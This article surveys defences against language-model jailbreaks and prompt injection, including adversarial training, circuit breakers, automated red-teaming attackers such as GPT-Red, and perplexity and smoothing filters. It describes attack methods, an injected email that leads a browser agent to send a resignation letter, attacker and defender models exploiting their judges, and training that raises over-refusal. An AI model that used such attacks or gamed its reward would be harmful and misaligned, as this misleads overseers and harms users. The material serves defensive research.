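| *w* = (9, 4), *b* = −3 | under 0.1% | 8% | 91% |

In a real model each embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers and the score isn't linear, so the search takes several steps. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten, with *ε* between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. They built two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses the three losses described above, with cut-offs on the toward and away losses. Without the cut-offs, training could keep lowering the probability of a harmful answer long after it had become negligible, because log *p*(*ŷ*) has no lower limit. CAPO adapts preference optimisation, training the model under attack to raise the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful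 answer. A built-in penalty keeps the model close to the original, so CAPO needs no separate utility data.

This greatly reduced the computation needed, though the exact reduction is uncertain. Computing one attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for R2D2, and one update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation as CAPO over the whole of training. However, they counted 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* describes 500, and a later estimate put R2D2's dollar cost at only about ten times that of CAT.

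It is less clear whether training on the attacks that need less compute protects a model against real jailbreaks. Users cannot type embeddings directly, and shifting an embedding by 5% to 10% will probably seldom produce the embedding of another token. A real jailbreak also changes many tokens at once and usually makes the prompt longer. Nearly all real attacks therefore lie outside the set that the model trains on, so the method works only if robustness extends beyond that set.

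The training made models considerably more resistant to jailbreaks. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, from 65% to zero. PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. The best result came from CAPO on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, where GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request. The test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. CAPO without the inner attack did not make Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, more robust, which shows that the added robustness came from training against attacks and not simply from the extra refusals.

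Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma versions' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could stand in for GCG. The reported significance level is what one would expect from only four trained models, all from the same family, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

CAT seemed to cause much less over-refusal than R2D2. A CAT version of Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from the same base, answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless commands. But CAT lowered Phi-3-mini's score on that test from 97.5% to 65%, while CAPO lowered it only to 90%.

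Researchers are still refining the approach. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight in training to the examples on which the model does worst. This applies the worst-case idea to the weighting of examples as well as to the change made to each one.

### Perturbing hidden activations

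Adversarial training can also apply the shift later, to the activations that the model computes from the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) splits the model into an early part *f*, which turns text into hidden activations, and a late part *g*, which turns those activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training adds the shift *δ* to the input *x* and computes *g*(*f*(*x* + *δ*)), while latent adversarial training adds it to the activations and computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*). The rest of the objective stays the same.

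Casper and colleagues argue that a model represents its input more abstractly in its later layers, so the internal processes behind a failure may be easier to trigger there than through any particular prompt. A single shift in the activations might then represent many undiscovered jailbreaks, so the argument does not depend on a real attacker being able to access the activations. Some shifts will produce states that no text could produce. Training against them wastes effort, but it may also compensate for attacks that the developer's search of real prompts would miss.

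In this early version the inner search was untargeted, meaning that it looked for any shift that made the right answer less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful one. On images, where the researchers tested 18 kinds of attack that training had not included, latent training improved the balance between accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but on text classification the advantage was about 1%. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger the researchers had planted in it.

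Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted, so the inner search looks for shifts that produce a specified harmful answer. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit on the size of the shift, and combined this with embedding attacks. The training is short. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used latent training for comparison, ran 500 training steps, with 16 steps for each inner search.

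Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: the original, one given extra refusal training, and one given the same training plus the embedding and latent attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

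Much of the improvement came from refusal training, which already included toward and away losses. The perturbations made the clearest difference against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable. This favours latent training, because R2D2 and CAT had been weakest against PAIR's plain-English attacks. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. In a parallel test on Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues' method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

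### Mixing rewordings with perturbations

Embedding and latent attacks take little compute but don't correspond to real prompts, while token searches produce real prompts but take far more compute. *MixAT* (2025) combines real prompts with embedding attacks. It first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, which takes a single call to a language model, and then searches for the worst small embedding shift around the rewording. In symbols, *T*(*x*) becomes the set of all *x*′ + *δ*, where *x*′ is a rewording of *x* and *δ* is the shift. Half of the training examples start from a rewording and half from the plain request.

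The paper also introduced a stricter score, which counts a request as broken if any of seven methods, including simply asking, gets a harmful answer. This matches the behaviour of a determined attacker more closely than an average over attacks does. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests, and its over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound risky.

| Training | Requests broken by at least one attack | Over-refusal | Estimated cost |
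|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 66% | $192 |
| CAT | 70% | 49% | $20 |
| Latent | 52.5% | 62% | $8 |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% | 6% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15% | 26% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 44% | $80 |

Persuasion almost never broke the model trained only on rewordings, but GCG broke it on 55% of requests. The CAT model withstood GCG, but persuasion broke it on 40%. MixAT reduced these figures to 12.5% for GCG and zero for persuasion. A version trained on rewordings and embedding shifts separately did worse than MixAT, with 22.5% of requests broken. The shifts seem more useful when they start from text an attacker might write.

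Another experiment in the paper provides the clearest support for the inner search. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on attacks computed in advance against the original model, instead of recomputing them as the model changed. At least one attack then succeeded on 52.5% of requests, up from 25% with recomputed attacks. A fixed set of white-box attacks becomes outdated during training, much as a fixed set of human attacks does after training.

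The over-refusal figures are harder to defend. MixAT made Llama 3 8B refuse 60% of the XSTest requests, although the method's scores on general knowledge stayed close to the original model's and *MixAT* describes it as having the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A published latent-trained version of the same model refused 36%, but attacks broke it on 40% of harmful requests, so the better choice depends on how much over-refusal a developer can accept. (The latent result in the table comes from the researchers' own attempt on Zephyr-7B, which they found difficult to tune.) The same latent-trained model may look almost free of over-refusal on one set of harmless requests and poor on another, so the low figures in the earlier papers deserve some suspicion.

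### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also change the model's internal states, but without computing any attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that training can aim to disrupt the states a model has to pass through to write a harmful answer, and that developers shouldn't try to anticipate what an attacker will type. The model has to pass through these states whatever the prompt, on their account.

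Representation rerouting compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, with negative values counted as zero. If the original activations point in the direction (1, 0), the loss is 1 when the trained model still produces (1, 0) and 0 when it produces (0, 1). Training therefore turns the activations until they are at right angles to those that used to lead to harmful answers, and the output often becomes incoherent. On ordinary text, a second loss penalises any distance between the two models' activations, which preserves normal behaviour.

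A model that already refuses would rarely enter the harmful states during training. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the harmful requests from some examples and keeping only the harmful answers, so that the activations resemble those of a model whose refusal has failed.

This is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the objective has no inner search for a worst-case *δ* and the training data contains no attacks computed against the model. It belongs with the white-box defences because the developer needs access to the activations. In the original tests it did better than R2D2 on average, but not against the attack R2D2 had trained on.

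| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with little loss of usefulness. Refusals of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3, and conversation scores fell by less than 1%. R2D2, CAT and MixAT had much higher refusal rates on XSTest, but the two tests aren't comparable, and Zou and colleagues could not have used XSTest fairly because their training data included it.

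Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic", which is a fair description of the training, but the developer still has to collect examples of harmful answers. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one. The developer therefore has to list harms instead of attacks, though that list is probably shorter. Later tests weakened the original robustness claims. Human red-teamers broke Cygnet, the product built on this method, on most requests, and Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with a few simple changes to an embedding attack.

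### Speech and larger models

Continuous attacks suit sound better than text because a recording is already a list of numbers, so an attacker can add a small disturbance and still have a recording to submit. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) trained two models that take spoken questions and answer in text. They alternated between rounds of harmful questions altered by an attack, paired with refusals, and rounds of ordinary questions, paired with helpful answers. The harmful questions came to four hours of synthetic speech, compared with 150 hours of ordinary speech.

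Under the strongest attack tested, the 3-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 71.2% of the time after adversarial training, up from 48.5% after ordinary safety training. It also gave relevant answers slightly more often. The 800-million-parameter model gave safe answers at most 33.3% of the time. These rates are probably too high, because the judge caught just 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe, but the same judge scored every model. The defence made attacks harder but did not stop them, even though the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

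All this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that leading companies sell. Most had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the MixAT experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues said they lacked the computing power to try a 70-billion-parameter model. Two findings give some reason to expect the results to hold for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within families of ordinary safety-trained models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and MixAT did as well on the Qwen model as on smaller ones. After training, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests to the Qwen model, down from 100%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it refused rose from 1% to 53%.

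Computing cost is unlikely to stop a large developer from using these methods. Training the Qwen model with MixAT cost about $53, and costs grew roughly in proportion to model size. At that rate, even R2D2 would cost only about $19,000 on a model a hundred times larger than the one it was built for. A production run would need many more requests and updates than these experiments used, but its starting cost would be far lower than that of GPT-Red's training.

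The history of image classifiers suggests other obstacles. When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, they observed that developers almost never used the best defences against adversarial images. They attributed this to the computing required, the loss of ordinary performance and the narrow range of attacks the defences could stop. The over-refusal in the MixAT tests is also a loss of ordinary performance. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) credits latent training with making large-scale adversarial training practical, but argues that it still covers too narrow a range of harmful behaviour, because each inner search aims at an answer chosen in advance. The paper proposes removing the fixed answer so that the search can draw out varied harmful responses from plain requests.

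## The case for automated attackers that need no access to weights

Gradient searches produce numerical shifts that cannot be entered as text, or strings that few people would type. A language model can instead attack another model in ordinary text. It writes a prompt, reads the reply and learns from the result, much as a human red-teamer does, but the number of attacks depends on computing power rather than hiring. The attacker can also train against each improved version of the target, which should keep its attacks from going out of date. Fixed collections of human prompts do go out of date, as did the precomputed gradient attacks in the *MixAT* experiments.

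### How the training loop works

An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the target to write malware, and writes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge scores how fully the answer achieves the goal. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Some projects use the trained attacker only for testing. Others also train the target to give safer answers, then repeat the loop with both updated models. The developer needs the target's weights to train the target, but the attacker has no access to them.

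In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) built a simple attacker of this kind from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A much larger model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker earned the lowest reward for output that contained no usable attack, slightly more for a failed attack and a high reward for a successful one. After training, it was better than the original model even at goals it had not trained on, as measured by detectors that were not used in the training.

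Several of these projects, including Nvidia's, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker tries the same goal several times, and each attempt receives an advantage of (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is its score and *μ* and *σ* are the group's average score and standard deviation. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the advantages are −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and 1.68. Training makes the fourth prompt more likely and the others less likely. If the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's score, its advantages are the same numbers with the signs reversed, and it learns to avoid the answer it gave to the fourth prompt.

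The defender learns nothing when all of an attacker's attempts get the same score, whether they all fail or all succeed to the same degree, because no attempt is better or worse than another.

The attacker and defender models can also learn to exploit the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave no reward to attackers that wrote the harmful answer themselves instead of a prompt, or to defenders that switched to another alphabet when the request was in English. OpenAI's attacker models found ambiguities in the scoring rules. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Training on attacks like this would teach the defender little about security.

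### From one trained attacker to two competing models

Perez and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, which stayed fixed, with a classifier for toxic language as the judge. In 2023, Ge and colleagues trained the target as well in MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming). In each round, the attacker learned from prompts that had worked, and the target learned safe answers to them. *SEAS* (2024) also improves both models over repeated rounds, using data that the models generate.

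Later projects update the attacker and defender more continuously. In Self-RedTeam (Liu et al., 2025), a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues (2025) trained two separate models on preferred and rejected outputs, in the style of DPO. They reported that GRPO was unstable for this purpose.

Bullwinkel and colleagues made GRPO work in a system called AdvGRPO. They first trained the attacker alone, against GPT-4.1, and then alternated between updating the attacker and the defender. The defender also received harmless requests and earned rewards for helpful answers to them, so it could not do well by refusing everything. Training the attacker first mattered because a weak attacker gives the defender little to learn from. Without this step, the average success rate on one set of jailbreaks was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, though results varied widely between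 runs.

The attackers' skill came from training. A trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 90% to 91% of requests to GPT-4.1, while the best model in the comparison with its refusals removed succeeded on only 52.5% to 55%, even with several turns of conversation.

The next table compares defenders built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its first three columns of figures give attack success rates. WildJailbreak is the collection built for *WildTeaming at Scale*, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of jailbreaks that people shared online.

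| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 6.4% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks, while AdvGRPO kept over-refusal and general knowledge close to the original model's. The larger attacker produced a more robust defender. Over-refusal was much lower than the 26% and 60% that MixAT had reached on the same harmless requests. However, the models differed, and these defenders were tested on fixed sets of prompts, whereas the MixAT tests included attacks computed against the defended model. The table therefore supports the claim that automated training can preserve usefulness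 better than it supports any claim about which defence is stronger.

### Why attacks lose variety

During training, AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, a weakness that was not visible in its average scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowness may explain why the defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts, which look unlike anything the attacker wrote.

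The reward itself encourages the attacker to use fewer kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker uses two framings equally often, and one works 60% of the time and the other 40%. The first does better than average, so training favours it until the second almost disappears, even though the second still works 40% of the time. The defender then gets plenty of practice against the first framing and almost none against the second.

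OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. The researchers therefore rewarded attacks for differing from one another as well as for succeeding.

It is hard to define what counts as a different attack, because an attacker can rephrase the same trick endlessly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing remedies that encourage more randomness in the choice of tokens. One slightly increased variety but was difficult to tune, and the other kept the choice of words random but left the dominant strategy unchanged. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies instead, or training against several different defenders, which OpenAI had meanwhile tried at a far larger scale.

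### Hardening ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI first described its newer attackers in connection with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Any email or web page the agent opens may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find these injections before outside attackers do.

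The attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act, which the attacker used to revise the draft. OpenAI does not show outsiders these reasoning records, and it regards access to them as an advantage over real attackers. The attacker didn't use weights, but it knew much more about its target than an ordinary user would.

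In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and that some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

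OpenAI trained the Atlas agent on the new attacks and released the updated model to all users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so the example shows how quickly a developer can turn an attack into training data, but not how much protection the training gives. OpenAI described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

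### One round of self-play in GPT-Red

Seven months later, in July 2026, OpenAI announced an attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defenders, mostly on tasks adapted from those already used to teach the company's models to browse, write code and handle email. This makes it practical to widen coverage, because each new skill comes with tasks that an attacker can try to disrupt.

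Wallace and colleagues limited GPT-Red to changes that a real attacker might manage. For an injection, it can alter one tool response, such as a search result, or a small number of unimportant files. It cannot alter the tool itself or files that hold the user's instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did. It needs no access to the weights, but it often receives token probabilities, which can show that a change brought the defender closer to complying even when the attack failed.

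Each round of training then runs as follows:

1. The training system selects a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as deleting files or sending out a secret key.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and other language models check that the attack obeys the limits. An invalid attack earns nothing.
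5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system checks separately whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The separate checks in the sixth step discourage over-refusal. A defender that abandons the user's task as soon as it detects anything suspicious stops the attack but misses the reward for completing the task.

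For jailbreaks, the reward comes from a judge that scores the defender's answer against the most harmful answer possible for that request. GPT-Red tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or by giving only safe help. Two filters remove attacks that would earn undeserved rewards. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or another superficial change, since the answer would give the user no new information. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

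GPT-Red tests its drafts through a tool and can also write programs that generate and test many variations. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Wallace and colleagues measured the value of feedback from replies using an attacker with no special training. For the same number of queries, this attacker succeeded more often when it could revise a draft after each reply than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

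### One defender or many

OpenAI's early experiments used a single defender, and the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as AdvGRPO's did. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, largely prevented this.

Training an attacker against several defenders can help it learn to adapt. Suppose one framing works 80% of the time on defender A and 10% on defender B, while another does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the same framing succeeds 45% of the time on average. If it first works out which defender it faces, it can choose the better framing and approach 80%. Training therefore rewards the attacker for keeping both framings and for probing its target. The benefit would disappear if one framing worked equally well on every defender, so the defenders need different strengths.

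Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders. They tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight, and many failed. The attacker had evidently learned different strategies for different defenders.

They also tested whether the defender has to keep changing. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking it, but they were worse against others and more likely to repeat themselves. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, old or new.

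The most direct evidence for the method comes from a controlled comparison in which a smaller GPT-5-series defender trained against one of three attackers: an ordinary language model prompted to attack it, the same kind of model that could also query the defender, or an attacker that was itself learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on tests held out from training. The experiment covered only direct injections, which come from the user.

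OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as it would for a production model's reinforcement learning. Few other organisations could afford this. The AdvGRPO results suggest that smaller developers can still get some benefit from the method, although it may be harder to keep the attacks varied with one small attacker and one defender.

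### How well GPT-Red attacks

When it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI reported that the model broke 84% of the scenarios in a replica of the late-2025 injection contest, compared with 13% for people. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

The gap is large, but the 13% probably reflects typical human attacks rather than the most that the best human attackers could achieve, because the technical paper describes the same comparison as one of average success rates. GPT-Red also had a tool for testing many drafts on the defender before submitting one. GPT-5.5 improved considerably when given the same tool, so part of GPT-Red's lead came from the tool rather than from self-play.

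Training made a bigger difference on harder tasks. OpenAI asked GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. Both models could choose the order and carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The successful attack included false information suggesting that the message came from a trusted administrator. One vending machine is a small sample, but the attack worked outside the simulation where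 GPT-Red developed it.

### How much GPT-5.6 gained

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections to train GPT-5.6. The largest reported gain was against fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI chose GPT-5.1 for comparison because it had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

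Harder tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of training. The company ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every held-out test and 89% in the best one. This is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of known attacks. But some of the strongest new attacks still worked almost half the time, though an average attacker would do worse.

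In the contest scenarios, where GPT-Red had full use of its tools, under 4% of its new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures OpenAI later published for all three versions of the model. Indirect injections, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's tests and do not measure the chance of a breach in a real product. OpenAI had also switched off the outside safeguards that normally help protect the model.

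OpenAI reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests by default. It gave no over-refusal rates, so it is hard to compare GPT-5.6 with models from the white-box experiments on this point.

The main weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender against it and then used the same attacker to measure the result. A defender may learn to resist GPT-Red without becoming equally good at resisting other attackers. The human attacks from the contest provided only a partial check, because they were old when GPT-5.6 resisted them, and people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not produced.

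The results also concern prompt injections far more than jailbreaks. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks hidden in images. Its success at writing fake search results does not show that it can find every way to obtain dangerous chemical instructions.

### The models since July

OpenAI has continued this training with its later models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on new attacks from GPT-Red and on attacks from Gray Swan's injection contests.

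| Attack success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's injections, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

On GPT-Red's indirect injections, Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of Sol's. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was smaller. Within 15 attempts, those attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts were independent, these rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a reduction of about 3.5 times. One explanation is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan used a selection of 1,810 attacks from different scenarios and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan's test is still the best available check by an outside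 organisation, and it confirms a real but smaller gain.

When a defender very rarely fails, the next attacker also becomes harder to train. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which each stronger defender helps to train a stronger attacker, but an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. At a success rate of 0.21%, only about 3% of groups of 16 independent attempts would contain at least one success. OpenAI can probably postpone this problem by using harder tasks, allowing more queries, giving partial rewards, and starting each attacker from a more capable model. It may still need people to notice kinds of attack that the current attacker does not try.

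OpenAI has also extended automated testing to jailbreaks. For Astra, it assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates and earlier models did worse, but the comparison favours Astra because the attackers had written the prompts to break those earlier models.

A second test used attackers that could read each reply and change their approach over several turns. These attackers were quite different from the ones in training, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any allowed attempt. It again improved on earlier models. This result is more convincing evidence of general resistance, because the attackers could adapt and had not contributed to the training. OpenAI ran both tests without the filters that surround the model in normal use.

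Automated attackers can also help improve those filters. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and then improved the outer safeguards to cover them.

Refusal behaviour may not carry over from one model to the next. Before the latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions, some with the outer biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, without those classifiers, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved this way.

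SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after it received access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The episode shows that a developer with very strong automated attackers can still miss a serious weakness that outsiders find quickly. The weakness was a lapse in refusal rather than a newly discovered jailbreak, and it does not show that GPT-Red's training had failed. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests, including those that SecureBio tested before the fix.

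## The case for filters and classifiers around the model

In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the production safeguards made up for a lapse in the model's own refusals. Supporters of filters and classifiers argue from cases like this that the model itself need not be robust if something else checks its inputs and outputs.

A guard also has a simpler job than the model, since it only has to decide whether to let text through. Training it to be stricter doesn't make the model worse at anything else, and when a new jailbreak appears, the developer can update the guard without changing the model. A second layer can also greatly reduce failures. If the model fails on 10% of attacks and the guard misses 5%, only 0.5% get past both, as long as their failures are unrelated. They may well be related, since a disguised request that gets past one language model can also get past a guard built from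 another.

### Filters for unreadable text

The earliest guards looked for text that no person would write. GCG strings are mostly gibberish, so a language model finds their tokens hard to predict. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured this with perplexity. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

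A token that the model gave a probability of 1 in 2 adds 0.7 to the sum, while one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2. The filter blocks any prompt whose average per token is above a threshold. A long, ordinary request can hide a short string of improbable tokens by lowering the average, so a second version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens.

These filters stopped almost every GCG string on five small models. The simple version also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version flagged 9%, rates that Jain and colleagues considered too high for blocking prompts outright. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, reports that Alon and Kamfonas also found many false alarms when using perplexity alone.

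A perplexity filter has no threshold that can separate a jailbreak in plain English from a harmless request, because both have the perplexity of ordinary text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that such a filter worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable strings but poorly against an attack that writes readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger the filter. Gibberish attacks can be adapted to evade it, as *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) showed by producing strings with lower perplexity than natural prompts.

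### Voting over altered copies

GCG strings are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about 10% of a string's characters usually destroyed its effect. Their defence makes *N* copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each copy, and has the model answer all of them. If a judge labels more than half of the answers harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one.

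Suppose each altered copy has a chance *a* of drawing a harmless answer. With five copies, the defence works if at least three answers are harmless, which has the probability

10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵

If the changes usually break the attack, so that *a* = 0.8, this comes to 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%. Ten copies raise it to over 99%. But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it reduces protection when the attack usually survives. If *a* = 0.3, five copies protect the user only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy.

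Fluent jailbreaks often survive SmoothLLM because a sentence with a few wrong letters still means much the same thing, so most altered copies of a persuasive request remain persuasive. In the original tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR's readable prompts, it reduced the success rate by 60% across four models, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tried to close the gap between the two attacks by altering the copies in ways that preserve their meaning.

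Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while their defence rarely needs more than 20 per prompt. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because the attacker only has to find a string once, while the defender must process extra copies of every prompt from every user. Altering the prompts also lowers the quality of the model's answers. At a mild setting with 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One variant avoids most of this loss by using the altered copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt.

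SmoothLLM also came with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that an attack always works until a fixed number of characters have changed, and always fails from then on. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee instead.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

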